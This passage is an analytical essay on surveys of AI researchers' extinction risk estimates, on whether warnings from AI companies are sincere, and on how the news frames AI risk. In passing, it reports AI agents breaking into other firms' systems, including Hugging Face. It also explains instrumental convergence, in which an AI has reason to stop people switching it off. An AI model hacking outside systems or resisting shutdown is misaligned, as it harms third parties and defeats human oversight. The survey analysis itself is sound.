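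The next wave took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the findings, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. Across the three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median doubled in a year, but people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so it can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In the later survey, 51% of respondents gave an answer of 10% or more, so the median would have stayed below 10% if two in a hundred had chosen a smaller number. In 2023, between 38% and 51% had given at least 10%, depending on the question. Concern probably rose, but by less than the medians suggest.

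The median also changed little over a longer period. It was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a different team, surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and found a median of 2% for an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Substantial concern among AI researchers therefore predates both ChatGPT and the resignations and break-ins of 2026.

Researchers also disagree more than the middle of the distribution shows. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives figures for a December 2024 survey, evidently this one. A quarter of respondents answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some answering 100%. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which seems true of the size of the risk. One of his readers replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, so the disagreement may matter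 less than it appears.

Individual respondents' probabilities are rough too. In 2023, the organisation randomly gave some people a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though the general question includes every such case. In the 2024 wave, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is strange, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why it is so large.

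### Asking an open question

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024, the team, at University College London, surveyed people who had posted AI papers in an online archive since 2020. Of the 4,260 responses it analysed, 3,718 included an answer to this question.

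In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them by hand because automated sorting had worked badly. Each answer could receive up to three labels. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). The figure for existential risk was 3.4%, or about 126 people.

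The team's 3% figure is therefore accurate, but it depends on how the coders divided answers into categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately. Someone who fears that people will permanently lose control of AI is describing an existential risk, even if she doesn't mention extinction. The three labels together account for at most 8.4%, and probably less, because one answer could carry more than one label. Some of the malicious uses could also be catastrophic, but Karanam notes that few respondents specified the kind of misuse they had in mind.

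The figure also looks less striking beside the rest of the list, where bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and environmental harm 1.3%. Nobody would conclude from this that AI researchers dismiss bias and privacy. When people can name only one worry out of dozens, each gets a small share. O'Donovan and colleagues call the result a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and infer that researchers see AI as "normal" technology. Their results show that extinction is not the first worry most researchers think of, but the question wasn't designed to measure whether researchers consider the risk negligible.

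Another result fits the "normal technology" reading better, though it is also compatible with a sizeable p(doom). When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 87% of the researchers said the benefits were greater or the two were about equal, and 9% said the risks were greater. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and gives a 5% chance of catastrophe may well think the benefits are greater.

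Researchers' concerns varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. About half of the sample (51%) agreed that it is. About 5% of this group worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Those who disagreed were more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%).

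### How both results can be true

Suppose that 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% but worry most about misinformation. All 100 would report a real risk if a survey asked a closed question about extinction, but all would name misinformation if it asked an open question about their greatest worry. Without inventing anything, one newspaper could report that every expert fears extinction and another that no expert mentions it.

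The AI Impacts survey contains good evidence that something like this is happening. In December 2024, respondents rated how much concern various scenarios for the next thirty years deserved. According to Portfolio, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% of a powerful AI with badly set goals. The researchers' median estimate for extinction or something comparable was 10%, but they put misinformation well ahead of it as a concern, roughly the order the UCL team found with its open question.

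A smaller study combined both kinds of question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered ratings of 24 risks from 272 AI experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10% chance of turning catastrophic by 2030. But when they had to pick their three top concerns, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports. (The bar for a catastrophe was also much lower than extinction. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough, and a single bad hurricane can cause that.)

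Respondents may not mean the probabilities they give, and may produce them only because someone asked. A person who truly believed in a 10% chance of extinction, which amounts to 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, would arguably not name fake videos as her greatest worry. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes colleagues who say that AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, yet seem to live as they did before.

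Some experimental evidence supports this suspicion. AI Impacts discusses a study in which people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that nobody else seems to have replicated this result. It adds that a respondent who thinks the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

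That reply deals well with rounding, but it is weaker against the possibility that people say "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys give much stronger support to the claim that most AI researchers do not dismiss the risk than to any particular percentage. The gap between the number researchers give and how much they worry also has innocent explanations. Many people are more troubled by harm they can already see than by a larger harm that may never come, and a computer scientist may worry most about a problem she feels able to address.

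### Familiarity with the arguments

Some researchers may give low estimates of the risk of catastrophe because they have studied the arguments for it and rejected them, and others because they have never come across them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out which is more common. He surveyed 111 people, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. An AI safety fellowship in Cambridge funded the work, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship.

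The best-known finding is that 77% (78% in the paper's abstract) agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". People can agree with this without being alarmed. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. These views are compatible, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

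Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, an AI trying to cure a disease and an AI trying to make money would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both would have a reason to prevent it. In the detailed results, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it. More than 37% had therefore heard of it, because some of the 63% had too. These results don't support the abstract's statement that only 21% had heard of it.

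Respondents who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But the correlation is weak, at −0.23, which would account for about 5% of the variation in answers. The handful of safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else, may have produced part of the correlation. The cause could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about it.

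Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that reading the arguments changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and respondents reacted much the same to very different texts. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Respondents also read for only a few minutes, which isn't enough to learn a subject well.

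The much larger AI Impacts survey is evidence against Field's explanation. In 2023, researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else. Those who had thought about them a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. Ignorance of the arguments therefore probably explains only a small part of the disagreement.

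### Who answers and who asks

Most researchers who receive an invitation ignore it. The table shows how many answers each team ended up with.

| Survey | Invited | Analysed | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | 14% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 (Portfolio) | 19,874 | 1,580 | 8% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| Field, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

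Published response rates are higher than this because teams count respondents differently. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, which includes everyone who started their survey, but about 5% of those invited finished it. Portfolio gives 10% for December 2024, but that figure includes people the organisers had invited by mistake and later removed.

In principle, response rates this low could badly distort the results. In the 2024 wave, about 760 people, or half of those who answered, put the risk at 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the share among all invited researchers would be less than 4%. That assumption is unrealistic, but the survey's accuracy depends heavily on whether people who reply resemble people who don't.

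AI Impacts has done more than the other teams to check for bias in who responds. It paid respondents $50 and sent many reminders so that people without strong opinions would also take part. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The organisation also looked up details about people who hadn't replied. Women were underrepresented and expected less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also underrepresented, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the overall estimate.

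The best check compares respondents by how much they had thought about superhuman machines. Those who had hardly thought about them gave the same median as the rest, and they are unlikely to have filled in a questionnaire to promote fear of such machines. This makes it implausible that activists inflated the 5%. The check is less useful for detecting whether skeptics refused to take part because they found the survey silly or harmful. Of 12 people who explained in 2024 why they had declined, two mentioned concerns of this kind, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems, but 12 people out of thousands are too few to support a conclusion.

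O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the series on different grounds, saying that it comes from an organisation focused on existential risk and treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also argue that asking only for a probability leaves no room for other ways of seeing AI's dangers. AI Impacts replies that people had often claimed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that even unreliable guesses are enough to disprove this. It also points out that funding for such work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please its funders.

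That answer covers only the crudest sponsor effect, in which a team bends its results to please its funder. A team can also affect what the public hears through its choice of questions. An organisation worried about extinction asks for the probability of extinction and gets estimates of it. The UCL team, which studies the social effects of science and regards existential risk as speculative, asks people for their single greatest worry and gets a long list of social problems. Both teams published their questions, and both sets of answers look sincere. But anyone who saw only one of the surveys would have a distorted picture, probably from the side they already trusted.

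Survey results depend as much on who is asked as on which question is used. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), only 33% of people who work with AI had a favourable view of its long-term impact. Estimates of existential risk differ even more. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from organisations that work on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their knowledge may justify a higher estimate, but people also choose such jobs because they are already worried.

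All the large surveys probably underrepresent researchers at frontier AI companies. AI Impacts draws its sample from conferences where these companies now publish less, and more than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked at universities or other research organisations. Interviews can partly fill this gap. Of 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities interviewed in August and September 2025, 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive progress.

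The 25 interviewees were hand-picked, so 20 out of 25 can't be read as 80% of the profession, and the subject of the interviews must have brought that risk to mind. The difference between academics and company researchers is more useful, because it suggests that the large surveys may understate how seriously the people building the best systems take rapid self-improvement. That difference shouldn't be extended to industry as a whole. In the UCL survey, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but most firms that employ AI researchers don't build frontier models.

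### Anonymity, incentives and honest answers

A confidential survey protects both worried and skeptical researchers from employers and colleagues, which removes much of the fear of criticism that Caviola and colleagues found among machine-learning researchers. But it doesn't remove the pressure that researchers have internalized. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* traces the caution of academic AI researchers to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. Someone trained to regard predictions as unscientific may give a low number, or skip the open question about superhuman AI, even when the answers are confidential. Respondents may also doubt the promise of confidentiality, particularly if the surveyors wrote to them by name and need to pay them.

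The experts who rated 24 risks used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. According to IDM, this limits the pressure to conform. Participants don't have to defer to a famous professor if they can't tell which comments are the professor's. However, they can still see that most people disagree with them and shift towards the majority view for that reason.

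Anonymity also has a drawback, because respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to give people a reason to think hard in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts, on AI and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts about the next few years. They had no practical way to reward accurate forecasts about 2100 or extinction, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for correctly predicting what other participants would say. They also rewarded persuasive explanations.

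Rewarding people for predicting one another's answers gives them a reason to study the other side's view, but a participant can predict others well while being completely wrong about AI. It also tests for pluralistic ignorance, since it shows whether people know what their peers believe. The participants who were most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, whereas pluralistic ignorance would have led them to underestimate it. However, people who enter a tournament on existential risk are less likely than most to feel alone with their fears.

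The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about AI. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. IDM's article gives the tournament's estimate of extinction as near 3%, which is correct only for the experts. A writer who wanted to reassure people could have quoted the superforecasters' estimate just as accurately.

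The participants argued for months, in teams and in writing, with money at stake and access to the other side's best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The disagreement may rest on general assumptions, such as how often dramatic predictions come true, which no single argument about AI can shift. It may also have persisted because nobody was going to score the forecasts for 2100, so the participants could keep their views without being embarrassed later.

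Neither group's credentials are enough reason to side with it. The experts know more about AI, but some of them chose the field because AI frightened them. The superforecasters have a record of good judgement on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may not carry over to a technology that doesn't exist yet. In spring 2026, superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a median date of 2047 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives this century, and the experts gave 2050. The superforecasters are therefore not simply people who doubt that AI will progress.

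### Small surveys and large headlines

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews published a survey of 103 AI researchers, and one outlet led its report with the nearly 40% who wanted to slow AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported first that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The two reports may describe the same survey. For example, if 40 of the 103 researchers chose "slow" and 13 chose "stop", then 39% wanted to slow development and 51% wanted to slow or stop it, and both reports would be accurate.

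With 103 respondents, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. "More than half" of respondents could therefore easily correspond to a minority of the profession or a comfortable majority. This margin assumes that the 103 were a random sample, and a larger sample wouldn't help if the people who replied were unrepresentative.

The 2024 wave of the AI Impacts survey had about fifteen times as many respondents, and their answers were more evenly divided. Asked what pace of global AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share who wanted a much slower pace had risen from 5% to 9%. Opinion may have moved further after the events of summer 2026, but we can't tell by comparing these figures with a later survey, because different people answered a different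 question. The 2024 results alone could be reported as showing that a third of AI researchers want to slow down, or that nearly two thirds do not.

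## When a speaker's motive counts against a warning or a reassurance

Most people who know enough about frontier AI to be worth quoting have a salary, a grant or a reputation that depends on the field. A listener who can't follow the technical arguments may therefore ask who benefits from each claim. People on both sides of the debate use the answer to dismiss their opponents, and sometimes they are partly right.

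### What warners stand to gain

The most common accusation is that warnings are advertising. Suppose two companies sell software for drafting contracts. One says its program saves time, and the other says its program is so powerful that governments ought to watch it. A buyer may well conclude that the second program is better. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) quotes François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, who said that making people fear your work is a good way to make them think it is powerful. It also quotes the newspaper columnist Brian Merchant, who argued that a company selling fearsome power doesn't need to worry about scaring customers away.

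Their main example is a New York Times profile of Anthropic from July 2023. Anthropic's staff told the reporter how much they worried about AI, and some mentioned a 20% chance of imminent doom. The company also said its training method produced a chatbot that misbehaved less than others. The profile appeared on the day Anthropic launched a new model. Anthropic surely welcomed the publicity, but newspapers often time company profiles to product launches, and staff can be frightened even if they have something to sell.

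Another accusation is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for safety audits, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it, while a start-up might have to close. A large company could therefore gain from frightening legislators into passing such a rule. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre, made a related charge in 2023 in Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. She noticed that when OpenAI called for regulation, it always added a qualifier, such as limiting the rules to artificial general intelligence or to models above some threshold. Such rules would exempt everything the company was already selling. Vox also reports that OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI rules.

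The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade thinks extinction talk helps frontier AI companies "recruit certain types of folks". Gulf News reports a suspicion that the companies describe worst cases to make their work seem important. Both charges are plausible, since an engineer with several job offers may prefer the company that says she will help save the world. But the same talk can drive staff away, as it did when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

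Weiss-Blatt and colleagues call the whole reaction a technopanic, a term for an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. Its signs, they say, include quasi-religious language, repeated references to films like *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping government control and silence about the downsides of the proposed remedies. They accept that a technology can cause a technopanic and still be dangerous. A correct warning about extinction would show most of the same signs, because anyone who expected the end of the world would sound apocalyptic and ask for drastic measures. Of the signs listed, only silence about the downsides is a fault whether or not the danger is real.

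Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, where Barkley also worked, applied the same idea to public opinion in September 2026. *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian article on a six-country poll, reports his remark that fear is outrunning experience for now. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. Inexperience may explain some of the public's fear, but it can't explain the fear among AI researchers, who have plenty of experience with the technology.

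### What reassurers stand to gain

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train large AI models. According to Dima, Huang and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, have played down the dangers of AI, opposed new regulation and accused people who warn about the dangers of exaggerating. If governments slowed AI development, Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips. Investors in AI companies have a similar reason to want less public alarm about AI.

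There is some direct evidence of this motive. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think companies like his would harm the world. He may also have sincerely thought Musk was wrong. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical".

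### Labels

In January 2026, Huang called the backlash against AI "extremely hurtful" and blamed it on "doomers" and their negative "narrative", according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. But much of the backlash has nothing to do with doom. The article mentions air pollution from a data centre in Memphis, the use of copyrighted work to train models, and scams. It also cites a poll in which about 64% of Americans thought the general population was unlikely ever to benefit economically from AI. People who object to the data centre's fumes aren't predicting human extinction, and Huang doesn't address their complaint by blaming doomers.

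"Accelerationist", a word for someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible, is used in the same way against the other side. Suppose an economist says that licensing AI models would delay useful medical software by two years. If her opponent replies that she is an accelerationist, he tells the audience what kind of person she is and leaves them to guess her motives, but he doesn't address whether her estimate is right.

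Labels also make people with different views look alike. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' examples of extreme rhetoric include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, the columnist Peggy Noonan, who asked for a pause of a few years, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argues that competition among AI systems will favour selfish ones, much as evolution favours selfish animals. That argument may well be wrong, since people choose which AI systems to copy and can reject the selfish ones. But readers need an objection like this one to know what is wrong with the argument, and they can't get it from the label "extreme rhetoric".

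Some people call themselves doomers or accelerationists, and the word is then a useful summary of their views. But a reply that consists only of the label, such as "That's doomer talk," avoids the argument. Adding "because the agents had no access to weapons" would give the reply an objection.

### The motive argument

The accusations share a structure:

1. The speaker gains if people believe the claim.
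2. The gain explains why she makes it.
3. So the claim deserves less weight.

Critics usually focus on showing that a speaker gains from a claim, but they need separate evidence that the gain explains why the speaker makes it. A doctor who earns money from operations may still recommend one because the patient needs it. To show that the money explains her advice, a critic has to show that she would probably have recommended the operation to a healthy patient too.

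If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, and an example with invented numbers shows how much weight the claim should lose. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected dangers are real. A listener who knows nothing else should put the chance that any one of them is real at 10%. An unbiased source warns about 80% of the real dangers and 20% of the others, so it issues 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones. After hearing one of its warnings, the listener should raise her estimate to 80/260, or about 31%.

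Now suppose the source profits from alarm and warns about 70% of the dangers that aren't real. It issues 80 correct warnings and 630 false ones, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 80/710, or about 11%. The same calculation applies to reassurance.

| What the source does | How often if the danger is real | How often if it isn't | Listener's estimate afterwards (10% before) |
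|---|---|---|---|
| Warns, with nothing to gain | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Warns, and profits from alarm | 80% | 70% | 11% |
| Reassures, with nothing to gain | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| Reassures, and profits from calm | 70% | 80% | 9% |

The biased warning provides almost no evidence of danger, but it doesn't push the listener's estimate below the 10% she started with. Even if the source warned just as often about imaginary dangers as about real ones, her estimate would stay at 10%. A speaker's motive therefore doesn't justify concluding that extinction is a myth because AI companies profit from talking about it, or that it is likely because chip sellers deny it.

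Weak warnings can still add up. Ten warnings from sources with the bias in the table would together raise the estimate to about 30%, almost as much as one unbiased warning would, but only if the ten sources judged the danger separately. Ten colleagues who share an employer and read the same internal memo may provide little more evidence than one of them would.

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves extra weight. Suppose a chip company would warn about 30% of real dangers but only 2% of imaginary ones, because a warning costs it sales. If it does warn, a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise her estimate to 62.5%. Critics and defenders of the AI companies therefore need to settle whether the companies gain or lose by warning. This is hard because fear may attract investors who want a share in something powerful, but it may also bring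 regulation, lawsuits and nervous customers.

A speaker's motive counts against only the parts of a warning or reassurance that the listener has to take on trust. Once outsiders have repeated a test that a company published, the company's motives no longer matter much. An argument that anyone can check is equally good no matter who makes it.

### What technology executives have said

In December 2024, a journalist compiled public statements by the heads of the largest technology companies and found that, among the current leaders, only Musk had explicitly said that AI could lead to human extinction. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said so. This pattern counts against the idea that talk of extinction serves the technology industry as a whole, because if it did, the heads of the largest companies should be among the most prominent people giving warnings.

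Most of the others played the risk down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped. Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how a microwave oven works. When asked about extinction, Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but didn't answer the question. Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception, because he acknowledged that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology. Executives at the same company sometimes took different public positions, as when Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

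This record is strong evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy. It is weaker evidence against the charge that warnings are marketing, because a critic could have predicted the same pattern from what each company sells. Amazon can sell goods and server space without persuading anyone that AI is extremely powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to offer investors in their early years except the prospect of extremely powerful AI, so if fear helps to sell anything, it should help them most.

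Changes over time are more informative. When Sam Altman warned about superintelligence in February 2015, OpenAI did not exist yet and he had no AI model to advertise. He sounded calmer as the company grew. In November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention extinction, and the only downside it specified was disruption to the labour market. In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also took a more optimistic focus, publishing a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go. If fear were good advertising, both men should have used it more as they had more to sell.

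A cynic could explain this too, by saying that Altman used fear to raise money for an organisation that presented itself as the safe one, then stopped when investors and regulators became more important. By September 2026 Altman was supporting a slower pace again, and the cynic could presumably explain that as well. But an account that attributes both the warnings and the reassurances to self-interest would have fitted whatever Altman said. More simply, he may have believed roughly what he said in 2015, and commercial pressure, new evidence or both may later have changed what he emphasised. An employee at one of the leading companies told the journalist that they had discussed the founders' fears in private with nearly everyone relevant, and that the concern was usually genuine. This is hearsay, but it concerns what people said when they had no audience to impress.

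Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition doesn't fit the simplest version of the capture charge, in which companies want strict rules to shut out rivals, unless they were holding out for rules they could write themselves. West's version fits the record better. A company can talk sincerely about rules for future superintelligence while resisting rules for the products it sells today, and the talk may help it delay rules on those products.

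### Money given up, and work that continues

People's sacrifices are better evidence of their beliefs than their statements. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which put his shares at risk, is hard to explain if he didn't mean what he said. He has since become well known, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused. His choice is little evidence of whether OpenAI's executives, the main targets of the charge that AI warnings are marketing, are sincere.

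Executives can make sacrifices too. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on American opinion about AI, says that Altman announced in September 2026 that OpenAI would not go public that year because of safety questions. Such a delay can be very expensive for a company that needs money for computing power. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another firm's systems, which gave it ordinary commercial reasons to wait, and it can easily reverse the decision. Warnings may also have hurt the industry's investors. Lennard, who suspects the companies of hype, concedes that AI stocks fell during the September warnings.

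The best argument that AI companies' warnings are insincere is that the companies kept building. If a man says his factory might blow up the town but keeps running it, people may suspect he doesn't believe it. The usual defence is that less careful competitors would take over if careful companies stopped. In The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, a round-up of commentary from September 2026, Ian Prasad Philbrick of Slate says some developers have "talked themselves into" this view. He calls it a "one-way ratchet toward greater AI risk", because every company can use the same excuse.

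Philbrick's criticism is serious, but it is about whether the developers are right to continue, not whether they are lying. A cynic would certainly keep building, and a sincere believer who thought her rivals were reckless probably would too, so observers can learn little about developers' sincerity from the fact that they keep building. They could learn more from whether a company stopped when its rivals had agreed to stop as well.

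### The criticisms of September 2026

Two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Lennard asked in The Intercept on 14 September why three billionaires would agree that their own products might be too dangerous, and whether this was more hype to draw in investment. She also noted that the people who would profit from spending on AI safety were likely the same people who profit from AI. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

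The timing fits other explanations at least as well. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Coxon had resigned only days before the executives spoke. Lennard's argument also doesn't depend on the executives being insincere. She writes that speculating about what the billionaires believe could waste a lot of time, and that talk of extinction is convenient for them whatever they believe.

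A Washington Post editorial, quoted in The Week, made a different criticism. It argued that the warnings "merit a certain skepticism" because people who work on AI have no "special knowledge" of machines that don't exist yet, and can't say how society will adapt. It also raised the concern that Congress would overregulate a promising technology. The Week notes that Bezos owns the Post and co-founded an AI company in 2025, so the motive argument applies to the editorial as well. His interest is a reason not to take the Post's verdict on trust, but readers can judge the point about special knowledge without trusting the Post. The point is correct in that nobody has seen a superintelligence, although researchers know more than most people about how present systems fail. The same ignorance also undermines any promise that future machines will be safe.

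Some critics don't fit the idea that only sellers are skeptical. Thomas Claburn of The Register, also quoted in The Week, found the warnings "unpersuasive" and thought a machine takeover would require "monumental human stupidity". Yet he wanted laws that would jail executives when their models do harm, which an industry mouthpiece would be unlikely to request. One could as easily find a motive for Guerrero-Saade to exaggerate the danger as to minimise it. He works for SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm that might do more business if people feared AI, and he also advises OpenAI.

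According to Dima, Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, told an interviewer who had asked about the summer's hacking incidents that some of the industry's messages may be marketing that exaggerates what its systems can do. A company may sincerely fear its technology and still exaggerate the abilities of the model it is currently selling.

Coxon and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic insisted that the fear inside the companies was real. That proves little, because a marketer would also claim to be sincere. What they said about their employers is better evidence. In the kind of marketing Weiss-Blatt describes, a company boasts that it is building something godlike and then points to how much it spends on controlling it. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence and Coxon's charge of gambling with people's lives would both be poor advertising for a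 safety-minded company, though a determined cynic might say that Anthropic gains by showing how freely its staff can speak.

### Whether the public thinks the warnings are sincere

Politico commissioned a poll on this question from the research firm Public First, which surveyed 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September 2026, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The firm also surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report, gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

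Respondents chose between two explanations of the warnings: that employees of AI labs truly believe "AI will kill us all", or that the warnings are a marketing strategy to draw attention to the labs' products. Dima reports that more people chose sincerity than marketing in all six countries. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% chose marketing in the United States. Donald Trump voters were more likely than Kamala Harris voters to choose it. Trump has called the warnings a "HOAX", which may have influenced some of his supporters, though he may instead have been repeating a view they already held.

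Landymore describes the 26% as doubting "AI leaders", whereas Dima's account of the question refers to employees, and someone could easily trust Hubinger and distrust Altman. Landymore also infers that the public is broadly "buying" what AI leaders say, but people can think a warning is sincere without believing it. They can also believe the warning and distrust the company. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

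The poll's two options also left out some likely explanations. Employees may be sincerely frightened while their company uses their fear in its publicity. Recruitment may also explain their sincerity. If Guerrero-Saade is right that doomsday arguments attract certain recruits, the companies will fill up with people who honestly believe those arguments, whether or not the arguments are true. An outsider could then trust each employee to say what they think and still have reason not to count their agreement as hundreds of separate judgements.

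## How news coverage selects and frames AI risks

Most people hear about AI risks from the news rather than from AI safety papers or people who work at frontier AI companies, so reporters and editors choose whose warnings and reassurances reach them. A newspaper that prints nothing false can still give readers a mistaken idea of what experts think through its choice of whom to quote and how to shorten their remarks.

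### From a claim to a headline

Suppose a university team publishes a paper forecasting a 5% chance that people will permanently lose control of important systems by 2060 if companies let AI agents run them without better monitoring. The team also thinks there is a 40% chance that companies will do this, so it puts the risk from this route at 2%. A press officer summarises the paper as a warning about permanent loss of control. A reporter writes a 600-word article, and an editor adds the headline "AI could escape human control for ever, scientists warn".

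The headline isn't false, because "could" fits any probability above zero. But the editor has dropped the condition, the probability and the date, which readers need to decide how worried to be. Reassurances lose their details too. People mostly remember Andrew Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars, not the reasoning that came with it.

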